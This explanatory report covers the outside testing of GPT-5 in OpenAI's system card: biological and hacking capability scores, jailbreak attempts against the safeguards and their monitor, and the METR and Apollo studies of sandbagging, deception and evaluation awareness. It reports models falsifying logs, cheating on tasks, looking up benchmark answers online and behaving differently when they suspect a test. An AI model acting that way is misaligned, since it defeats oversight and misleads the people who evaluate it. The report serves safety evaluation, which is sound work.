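# Third-Party Testing Reported in OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card (August 2025)

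## The system card and the groups that tested GPT-5

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model for safety, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. OpenAI published the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) with the model on 7 August 2025. Most of the card's results come from OpenAI's own staff. Nine named outside organisations also tested GPT-5, and OpenAI summarised their work in the card.

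Third-party testing usually means testing by an organisation other than the developer, whoever pays for it. A company that tests its own product may stop looking for problems too early. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a post about how the company works with outside assessors, gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for using them.

### What GPT-5 was at release

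GPT-5 was several models under one name. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, handled the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit.

Gpt-5-thinking is the reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes a long text called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI presents it as the successor to its earlier reasoning model, o3, so many of the outside results compare the two.

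Most outside groups tested gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI focused its external red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model or its safeguards fail) on that model, which was reasonable because the model built for hard problems was the most likely to show any dangerous ability GPT-5 had. But the choice left a gap, because the card contains no outside test of the hacking skill of gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller model that did noticeably better than gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's own simulated network attacks.

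Some groups also received a helpful-only version, which OpenAI trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Developers make such versions because refusals hide what a model can do. If the ordinary model declines to help with a dangerous virus, the tester cannot tell whether it could have helped. An attacker might still get that help with a jailbreak, a prompt that draws out content the model was trained to refuse. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5's biological abilities, could score only the helpful-only version on its longer tasks because the ordinary model refused every prompt in them.

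OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also commits the company to testing a version of the model with a negligible rate of safety refusals, using the most capable settings and the best tools it can give the model. The company still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out.

### The Preparedness Framework and the three decisions

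The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model's abilities require extra safeguards. The version in force at GPT-5's release is dated 15 April 2025. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas under it: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

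The decision starts with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets warning scores in advance. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper study, which may include work by outside evaluators. It then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI promises to bring in third parties only if it judges that a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible". Under the framework, outside groups could supply evidence about GPT-5 but had no vote on its release.

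**Biology and chemistry.** A model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could do this and described it as "on the cusp", but treated it as High. It said it did so mainly to prepare the organisation for later updates that might be more capable. It had made the same choice for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that carries out tasks on a computer for the user.

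That precaution shaped much of the outside testing. Because OpenAI treated the model as High, it added safeguards: training to refuse help with weapons, an automated monitor that checks biology-related conversations in two stages, and bans for users who persist. Several of the outside groups then tested those safeguards by attacking them.

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets without human help or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI judged that no GPT-5 model met it. On the company's own hacking exercises, gpt-5-thinking performed about as well as o3, and gpt-5-thinking-mini did better, but OpenAI considered its results still too weak to meet the threshold.

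In the AI self-improvement category, a model is rated High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI found modest gains over earlier models on its tests and placed gpt-5-thinking below the High threshold.

These decisions depended on testing to different degrees. OpenAI had assumed the worst in biology, so a test that understated the model's knowledge could do little to undermine that decision. The judgements on hacking and autonomy depended on tests showing that the model lacked certain abilities, so they could have been wrong if a test was weak or the model performed below its ability. Outside evidence could therefore contribute more to those two judgements than to the High classification in biology.

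Later models exceeded GPT-5's ratings most visibly in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) rates GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor, High in that area. On 3 September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But the GPT-5.6 models of August 2026 were still below High in self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting the framework itself.

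### Three ways of using outsiders

Outsiders contributed to the card under three arrangements, which differ in how much OpenAI controlled.

*Organisations running their own tests.* OpenAI gave some groups access to the model, and each used its own methods and reached its own conclusion. METR, a research nonprofit, measured GPT-5 with a technique from its earlier research. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave GPT-5 hacking challenges and judged what the results would mean for a real attacker.

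OpenAI also recruited individuals for red-team exercises that it designed. It reports that over 400 external testers spent more than 5,000 hours on its red-team campaigns in total, or roughly twelve hours each. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security tried to get help with planning violent attacks. They talked to gpt-5-thinking and o3 side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated which answers were safer. In another, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent ten days looking for jailbreaks through the API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model. The testers used their own expertise and ideas for attacks, while OpenAI chose the hypothesis, the comparison and how to count the results.

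*Questions by outsiders, run by OpenAI.* All five of OpenAI's own biology tests drew on outside authors:

- Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped to write two question sets, one on the stages of making a biological weapon and one on the unwritten know-how involved.
- SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, both nonprofits, supplied 350 unpublished questions on troubleshooting virology experiments.
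- FutureHouse, a research organisation, had published a set of multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols. OpenAI turned 108 of them into harder short-answer questions.
- Scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 protocols that they had used in the laboratory, with three troubleshooting questions for each.

A developer is less likely to give its model an easy test if outsiders write the questions, but this doesn't check how the developer prompts the model, grades the answers or describes the scores. For the questions on weapon-making, for instance, OpenAI used another of its own models, o1-preview, as the grader, and had itself checked how well that model's grading agreed with a biosecurity expert's.

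Only the organisations that ran their own tests did third-party testing in the full sense, because only they controlled both the test and the conclusion. OpenAI ran one set of SecureBio's questions, and SecureBio separately ran a larger set of tests itself, so it appears in two roles.

OpenAI defines third-party assessment differently, including independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and "probing" by subject experts, but not red teaming. As an example of probing, it describes a panel of experts who tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI says the system card shared this exercise, but the online GPT-5 card does not describe such a panel. In any case, experts who fill in a developer's survey are more like its recruited red-teamers than like an organisation that runs its own test.

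Gray Swan, an AI security company, is a borderline third-party tester. Members of the public attacked GPT-5 on its platform, but they tried to meet the criteria in ten scoring guides on biological weapons that OpenAI also used in its own campaign, and OpenAI reviewed a sample of the successful attacks.

### Where the outside results are

External evaluations appear in two parts of the card. The part titled "Red Teaming & External Assessments" has results from only two of the nine organisations, Gray Swan and Microsoft. Results from the other seven are spread through the long part on the Preparedness Framework.

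| Group | Kind of body in August 2025 | What it tested | Section of the online card |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological knowledge, design and laboratory planning | 6.1.1.6, under biology and chemistry |
| Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | Company | Hacking skill | 6.1.2.3, under cybersecurity |
| METR | Nonprofit | Autonomy, including AI research, sabotage and self-replication | 6.1.3.7, under AI self-improvement |
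| Apollo Research | Nonprofit | Covert and deceptive behaviour, evaluation awareness | 6.2.1, under sandbagging |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Safeguards against biological misuse | 6.3.3.4, under safeguard testing |
| Gray Swan | Company | Prompt injection; safeguards against biological misuse | 4.2 and 6.3.3.4 |
| Microsoft AI Red Team | Team inside OpenAI's investor and business partner | 18 kinds of harm, from malware to emotional dependency | 4.2, under prompt injections |
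| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government institute | Cyber, biological and chemical abilities; safeguards | 6.3.3.5, under safeguard testing |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | UK government institute | Cyber, biological and chemical abilities; safeguards | 6.3.3.5, under safeguard testing |

In the table, prompt injection means an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested.

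The system card's headings do not reliably show what each group tested. Microsoft's broad exercise appears under prompt injections, which are not among the 18 harm areas OpenAI lists for it. METR's work appears under AI self-improvement, though METR also tested whether the model could mislead its developers or copy itself and survive outside their control. Both of those risks are Research Categories in the framework, meaning that OpenAI studies them but has not yet set High or Critical thresholds. The two government institutes tested hacking and biological ability, but their entry is in the section on biological safeguards, and OpenAI reports no scores from their ability tests. Two other outside groups, which OpenAI does not name, spent two weeks testing prompt injections against ChatGPT's connections to other services.

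These results are scattered, which makes them easy to miss. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the published safety testing of eight AI developers. Its entries for GPT-5 list SecureBio under biology and Pattern Labs under cybersecurity, but omit METR under AI research and Apollo under scheming.

The online card also differs from the text of August 2025. On 24 April 2026 OpenAI added a section on gpt-5-thinking's chain of thought. It covers how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the trace, and how far the model can follow instructions about what to write there. OpenAI made these measurements itself, after release, so they are not third-party evidence, but they bear on the work of METR and Apollo, which both read reasoning traces. The new section comes before the one on the Preparedness Framework, so the section numbers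 in the table may not match older copies. The Future of Life Institute's page references place biology on pages 23–27 of the original PDF, cybersecurity on pages 27–35 and self-improvement on pages 35–43. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to respond better to users in distress, it published the new test results in a separate document, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, without changing the card.

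## Tests of dangerous knowledge, hacking skill and safeguards

SecureBio and Pattern Labs measured how much gpt-5-thinking could help someone planning a biological attack or a computer break-in. FAR.AI, Gray Swan, Microsoft and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to get past the safeguards meant to keep such help from users. In biology, the two kinds of results need to be read together, because a gap in the safeguards does more harm the more dangerous knowledge the model can provide.

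### Biological knowledge

SecureBio began with fixed sets of questions. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. 57 expert virologists helped to write its 322 multiple-choice questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. SecureBio also used a text-only version of the test, a set on human pathogens, a set on molecular biology, and World Class Biology, a set of open questions about things only a handful of specialists know. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the group's year, describes the last three as non-public, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data.

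A model's answers vary from run to run, so SecureBio ran every evaluation ten times. OpenAI published the averages:

| Question set | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3 | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.0% | – | 22.6% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% | 30.8% |
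| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% | – |

SecureBio concluded that gpt-5-thinking was about as capable as o3. The two models differed by 0.6 points on the main virology test, less than the typical spread between runs of the same model. The widest gap was on human pathogens, where o3 scored 4.6 points higher. xAI's Grok 4 scored in the same range on most of the test sets, so this level of knowledge was not limited to OpenAI's models.

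The human scores come from experts who answered only questions chosen to suit their expertise. In the original virology study, they could also use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, and o3 still beat 94% of them on the questions chosen for them. The models therefore have a large lead over specialists, but the comparison covers only answering questions.

The helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored lower than the ordinary one on several question sets, by almost 11 points on human pathogens. Developers make helpful-only versions to measure abilities that refusals would hide, but SecureBio saw few or no refusals on these questions, so removing refusals could make little difference. The extra training may have reduced the model's ability, and the two versions were also snapshots with different dates, 13 July and 26 July. Helpful-only o3 shows a similar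 drop. A helpful-only score is therefore not an upper limit, because someone who jailbroke the ordinary model might get better answers than SecureBio got from the helpful-only one. Refusals can also lower a model's score. SecureBio had to correct for them in a later report because Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of these sets.

This matters most for SecureBio's harder tests, which have only helpful-only scores because the ordinary model refused every prompt. Three of these were agent tasks, in which the model works through a problem in steps with software tools. The first was to design pieces of DNA that fit together, the second was to do so without triggering the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and the third was to write code for a laboratory robot. On a scale from 0 to 1, helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 0.975 on the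 first, 0.579 on the second and 0.15 on the third. Helpful-only o3 scored 1.000, 0.493 and 0.22.

OpenAI writes that the helpful-only model substantially outperformed experienced people on the agent tasks. That cannot be true of the robot task, where people scored 0.22. Where the model did outperform people, part of its advantage was probably in programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a later account of the same kinds of task, reports that the human biologists lagged most consistently in coding and varied a good deal, probably in motivation as well as skill. The model's low score on the robot task isn't a firm limit on what such models can do. When SecureBio let an older OpenAI model program a real robot, with an assistant passing error messages back to it, all three attempts worked.

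SecureBio also gave the helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 a long virology design problem, and they scored almost the same (0.825 and 0.830). The result depended strongly on how SecureBio configured the model. Its staff then questioned helpful-only GPT-5 by hand about selected hazardous topics and found it broadly similar to helpful-only o3.

GPT-5 performed about as well as o3, so it added little to whatever danger o3 already posed. It is harder to say how large that danger was, and Mueller and Donoughe call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a higher score on the virology test, about 54%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave to a limited set of organisations in June 2026.

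### Hacking skill

Pattern Labs gave gpt-5-thinking 36 challenges in three areas: evading detection, attacking a simulated network, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. In each challenge, the model had 50 turns to obtain a hidden string of text called a flag. Pattern Labs tried to draw out the model's best performance and repeated every challenge several times.

The model's average success rate was 51% in evasion, 35% in finding and exploiting flaws, and 49% in network attacks. OpenAI also reports that the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The total is 25 of 36, or 69%, which is well above the average in any area.

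The two figures differ because the model attempted challenges more than once. If it finds the flag in two of ten attempts, the challenge counts as solved, but the success rate is only 20%. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, so the number of solved challenges is the better measure of the danger. The average success rate matters more if a single failed attempt would expose the attacker. OpenAI does not report how many attempts Pattern Labs made, so it is unclear how many of the 25 solved challenges were solved by luck.

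Pattern Labs, now Irregular, saw the same unevenness when its staff read what the model had done. Its account describes moments when GPT-5 identified the right path but didn't take it, either because it doubted the path would work or because it pursued a simpler idea. GPT-5 did better in a simulated network of four machines where o3 had failed. After a direct attack failed, it explored further and found an indirect route close to the one the designers had in mind.

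Pattern Labs concluded that gpt-5-thinking would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. It also judged that the model could not automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or enable attackers to find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. Those two capabilities are almost exactly the conditions in OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, so the assessment directly supports OpenAI's decision not to rate the model High.

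Pattern Labs and OpenAI differed on whether gpt-5-thinking improved on o3. Pattern Labs found that it did, solving challenges o3 had failed and doing better on those both models solved. OpenAI found the two models about level on more than 100 public hacking exercises, and gpt-5-thinking completed none of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints. Neither result puts the model near the High threshold, but whether it looked like an advance evidently depended on the choice of tasks.

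Three months after GPT-5's release, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, a Palisade Research report, that they had entered the model in elite hacking contests built around the same sort of flag-hunting. In one of the year's hardest, it came 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and one place below the team ranked third in the world. This does not refute Pattern Labs' conclusion, because winning flags in a contest is still a long way from running an attack on a defended company. But it does weaken one of the grounds for that conclusion, GPT-5's failure on all four hard challenges. A model that could solve a quarter of all challenges at that level would still fail four out of four about a third of the time. The limit of 50 turns may also have held GPT-5 back.

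Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a newer, harder set of tests on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no intended route to a solution.

### Attacks on the safeguards

Microsoft ran the broadest tests. Over several weeks, more than 70 of its security and safety specialists attacked successive versions of gpt-5-thinking by hand, while an automated tool ran almost a million hostile conversations with it. Microsoft judged the model safer than o3 on severe risks such as malware and on harmful content such as hate speech. Generic one-message jailbreaks mostly failed. Attacks tailored to the model and spread over several messages sometimes worked, but they took much effort and usually produced only moderately harmful output. Microsoft found more room for improvement in how the model responded to people in mental or emotional distress.

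OpenAI's summary gives no success rate for any of the 18 harm areas, so Microsoft's finding is hard to check. Other testers soon reported getting harmful output from GPT-5. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quoted one of them, Martí Jordà of the company NeuralTrust, who had done so over a series of messages. Microsoft's finding allowed for such cases, but his result makes the missing success rates matter more.

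The results on prompt injection were mixed. Gray Swan found that gpt-5-thinking resisted the attacks in its benchmark better than any earlier model. The two unnamed groups that examined ChatGPT's connections to other services reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI fixed only some of the problems before release.

The remaining tests concerned biological weapons. An attacker seeking this information has to get past the model's safety training and then the automated monitor before OpenAI bans the account. Even if a jailbreak works on the model, the monitor can still block the answer from reaching the user.

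OpenAI recruited 19 biologists to look for jailbreaks through the API. They worked for about 380 hours and submitted 46 reports. OpenAI considered three of these practically useful for developing a weapon and says that the monitor would have blocked all three. Other recruits rated gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 in 60% of comparisons on biology and 65% of comparisons on planning violent attacks. In a third biology exercise, recruits tried to extract as much information as they could, measured against ten scoring guides. Results were similar for the two models, though o3 often revealed slightly more.

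Gray Swan opened the same ten guides to participants on its public platform, who made 28,367 attempts and succeeded 277 times (0.98%). OpenAI sorted the successes into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. It found that the monitor would have stopped 58 of the 60 and that the other two were grading errors. This is a good but limited result for the monitor. Even if the 58 were a random sample, stopping all of them would be compatible with missing about one success in twenty. The 0.98% rate is also per attempt, and a determined attacker makes many, so the safeguards depend a good deal on OpenAI noticing and banning people who persist.

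FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking the API. It found several partial weaknesses and one general technique that beat some of the layers of safeguards, although using it would have triggered action against the account. It also found a possible way past the monitoring system, but this made the output much worse. It found no jailbreak that got high-quality output past every layer. FAR.AI says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the new safeguards are stronger than those of o3 and that its work led OpenAI to make fixes.

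UK AISI had more success. It found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers any worse, but the monitor flagged those answers. One jailbreak evaded every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card.

OpenAI gave UK AISI unusual access to information about its safeguards, which may have helped it succeed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), published five weeks after the card, lists prototypes of the safeguards, a helpful-only model, the internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning traces of the monitor models. OpenAI could also switch off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. The company says that this let UK AISI find some failures that would be much harder for a malicious user to find. This is plausible because someone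 who can read why a monitor blocked a message has a far better idea of what to try next.

UK AISI and FAR.AI also differed in time and methods. UK AISI had been testing since May, while FAR.AI had a week. UK AISI attacked again each time OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and it used automated attacks alongside manual ones. FAR.AI, for which OpenAI mentions no comparable access, still found a possible, though poor, route past the monitor. Nobody gave equally skilled teams the same time and different documents, so the tests don't isolate the effect of inside information. Access probably made the jailbreak quicker to find. The weakness was there either way, and a patient attacker, or one who had obtained OpenAI's internal documents, might have found it too.

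OpenAI's main reply is that anyone developing such a jailbreak would have raised numerous flags and been banned. UK AISI agreed that, by the end of the testing, developing an attack took sophisticated techniques and raised many flags. However, OpenAI had turned off its banning system for these tests, so they showed that flags would appear but not how quickly a ban would follow or whether it would stop someone with several accounts.

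UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including some on settings that let harmful inputs or outputs through unchecked. OpenAI responded by changing the product, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers, and UK AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger.

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI put the same problem to a wider group. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions, from a fresh conversation and without alerting the moderation system. The first team to do so with several prompts would get $10,000. Testing began on 16 September 2025 and was open only to people OpenAI had vetted, who had to sign non-disclosure agreements covering their findings. The programme could therefore improve the safeguards without adding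 much to what the public knew about them.

### What the government institutes published

UK AISI's jailbreaks are the only government result in the card. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the safeguards, but the card includes none of its findings. The card also has no scores from either body's capability tests.

UK AISI's and CAISI's own statements in September 2025 added little. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, then refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. CAISI (2025) does the same. OpenAI's post includes nothing from CAISI on GPT-5, and its only detailed CAISI result is about ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two security flaws in that product and built an attack on them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed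 the flaws within one business day.

CAISI later published scores for GPT-5, but only to compare it with Chinese models. In its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI lists GPT-5 at 65.6% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and at 73.5% on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking contests. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7% and 46.9% on the same tests. GPT-5's large lead on Cybench calls for some caution, because when CAISI searched its records for cheating, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge by looking up the answer online, one for o3, and none for any other model. Three is a small number, but a score on public challenges can overstate skill if the model has internet access.

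CAISI reported in September 2025 that American models complied with 8% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 94% for the most secure DeepSeek model. GPT-5 was one of the American models, but CAISI gave only one figure for the group, so GPT-5's own rate could be higher or lower.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools the institute's results on models released up to October 2025, states that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The report also describes two unnamed models, released six months apart, and states that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. The institute has been more open about later OpenAI models, publishing its own evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking ability in 2026. It reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step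 attacks from start to finish.

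## Tests of autonomy and deception

METR and Apollo Research studied harm that GPT-5 might cause without a person intending it, unlike a biological attack or a computer break-in. METR mainly measured what the model could do on its own, and Apollo measured how often it acted deceptively when a situation gave it a reason to.

### METR's threat models

METR spent three weeks on gpt-5-thinking and considered three ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe:

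- *Speeding up AI research.* AI researchers work more than ten times as fast as they would without AI, which could bring on dangerous systems before anyone is ready for them.
- *Rogue replication.* The model gets hold of the resources it needs to run independently of people, keeps them, and evades attempts to shut it down.
- *Sabotage and sandbagging.* The model strategically misleads researchers about its abilities, or sabotages further AI development.

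METR tentatively concluded that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to pose any of these three risks. It also concluded that these findings would probably still hold after further development, as long as the improvement was no bigger than the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. METR wanted this safety margin because all three risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, before outsiders get access.

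### How METR measured ability

The main measurement was the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long skilled people need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one second and 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) became the task's length. AI agents then tried each task about eight times. To the results for each agent, the researchers fitted a curve:

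p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers fit β and h to the data. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. To get a margin of error, they recalculated h 10,000 times, each time with a fresh sample of tasks and attempts from the data.

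METR put gpt-5-thinking's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. Its figure for o3, 1 hour 30 minutes, lies inside that interval, so the interval alone does not rule out that GPT-5 was no better than o3. The gap between the two models is more trustworthy than either number, however, because Kwa and colleagues found that errors are highly correlated between models, since an unusually easy sample of tasks raises every model's score. The gap is also consistent with the longer trend. The horizon rose by half in under four months, a rate that would double it roughly every six months, and Kwa and colleagues had found that it doubled about every seven months since 2019.

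A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unattended for two hours or reliably do whatever a person could do in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. At 80% reliability, its horizon was 26 minutes. The people whose times set the scale were also new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. When METR tried the method on problems in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that software.

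The number also depends on how METR measured it. METR later identified seven problematic tasks in the set, and leaving them out raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human timings could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time hardly changed. Even an upward correction of that size would put GPT-5's horizon at only about five hours.

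### From ability to low risk

One of the three premises in METR's case for low risk is that the model's abilities were on trend and far below what the threats would require. METR explained the link between time horizon and threat most fully three months later, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in November 2025. To work ten times as fast, researchers would have to hand over nearly all their engineering to AI with little supervision, because checking and correcting an AI's code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Rogue replication would require a model to stay reliable while the police or fraud investigators were looking for it. METR judged that even a time horizon of 20 hours would not be enough for either.

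The twenty-hour figure is a judgement, but METR had some reason to think it cautious. AI agents usually do worse in real work than on tidy tasks with automatic scoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools made them faster.

METR's next premise was that gpt-5-thinking had not been hiding its abilities, which would have made the measured horizon too low. METR used a monitor built on o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to review the reasoning traces of 789 runs, and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. The same kind of review caught many cases of the model cheating on tasks, so at least some misconduct was visible in the traces. When METR's staff read traces themselves, they found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed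 its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named the exact task, and in others it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation.

OpenAI gives no detection rate for the o4-mini monitor. METR found that a later monitor, built on GPT-5, caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. A monitor with a similar detection rate would almost certainly flag a model whose traces often contained explicit sandbagging, but it could miss a handful of cases.

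The remaining premise was a set of statements from OpenAI:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces |
| The model's capacity for sandbagging and sabotage was not a large jump over existing models | The measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the traces harder to monitor than METR would assume |
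| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

METR could check the first premise by experiment. It measured the model's time horizon and examined failed runs, finding at least seven tasks where the model never succeeded and the failures reflected real limits. It could partly check the second premise by reading traces. It had to trust OpenAI for most of the third, since only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model or what tools it kept in-house. In the Codex-Max report, where OpenAI gave nearly the same assurances, METR wrote that it had not independently verified them and assumed they were true.

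The other two premises depend on those assurances. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep bad intentions out of its traces, 789 clean traces would be weak evidence. If OpenAI had a tool that greatly improved the model's performance, the estimate of 2 hours 15 minutes would be too low. METR acknowledged that it had used no rigorous countermeasures and that a capable enough model could have undermined its tests. It thought this unlikely, because faking the results robustly without being detected would take abilities well beyond those of current models. A model faking its scores would also have had to fail on just the right tasks to match the established trend. METR said OpenAI's background information still gave it much higher confidence than it had reached in earlier pre-release evaluations.

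### How often the model deceived

Apollo ran 26 evaluations across more than 180 environments and collected over 4,600 samples. It found that gpt-5-thinking took deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3 and 28% for the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking.

One of the evaluations tests whether the model falsifies logs. The model has to report results while under pressure to report false ones, for instance to keep a business going. By default, gpt-5-thinking was honest. When Apollo gave it a goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, it reported false results 3.4% of the time. When Apollo told it that this was its only goal and the sole measure of its success, the rate rose to 20.7%, and the model often cited that wording as its justification.

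Changing the wording multiplied the rate by six. The overall 4% depends on how many of Apollo's prompts put strong pressure on the model, and a set with more such prompts would have given a higher figure. As with the time horizon, the comparison with o3 is more informative than the number. Apollo also found deceptive reasoning in the model's traces before the covert actions, so these were not just careless mistakes.

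Apollo designed its test situations to bring out deception, so its rates do not describe ordinary use. OpenAI ran its own monitor over the traces from a large set of conversations typical of real use, and it flagged deception in about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 4.8% of o3's. About one flag in five was wrong on OpenAI's validation set, and the monitor counted minor lapses, such as leaving out sources, along with serious ones. Still, the rate was about half as high for gpt-5-thinking as for o3 in both Apollo's tests and OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when it could not complete a task, by giving it broken tools and impossible assignments and rewarding honesty, which probably explains part of the difference.

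The helpful-only model's 28% rate is harder to explain. Training a model to comply with any request may also make it more willing to deceive in pursuit of a goal. If so, the released model's low rate came largely from its safety training, and removing that training would also remove the protection against deception.

### When the model suspects a test

Gpt-5-thinking often reasoned about what a "typical eval" looks like or what the grader wanted. Given this evaluation awareness, a low rate of deception could mean that the model is mostly honest, or that it behaves well when it thinks someone is checking. If, for example, it recognised the test in half of its runs and never deceived in those, its rate in the other half would be about 8%, twice the published figure, and the rate in real use might be closer to 8%.

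Apollo used a grader based on o3 to estimate how often the model showed awareness of being tested, under both a broad and a strict definition. Awareness was less common in runs where the model acted covertly. This correlation is consistent with suspicion of a test making the model behave better, but there are other possible explanations. Some scenarios may look more artificial and also offer less temptation to deceive. The model may also sometimes reason at greater length, which would give it more chances to notice the test and to remember that deception is against its rules. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to keep the scenario fixed and change only whether the model believes it is being tested. Apollo also found that the model often took a deceptive action after considering that it might be in a test, so awareness did not reliably prevent deception.

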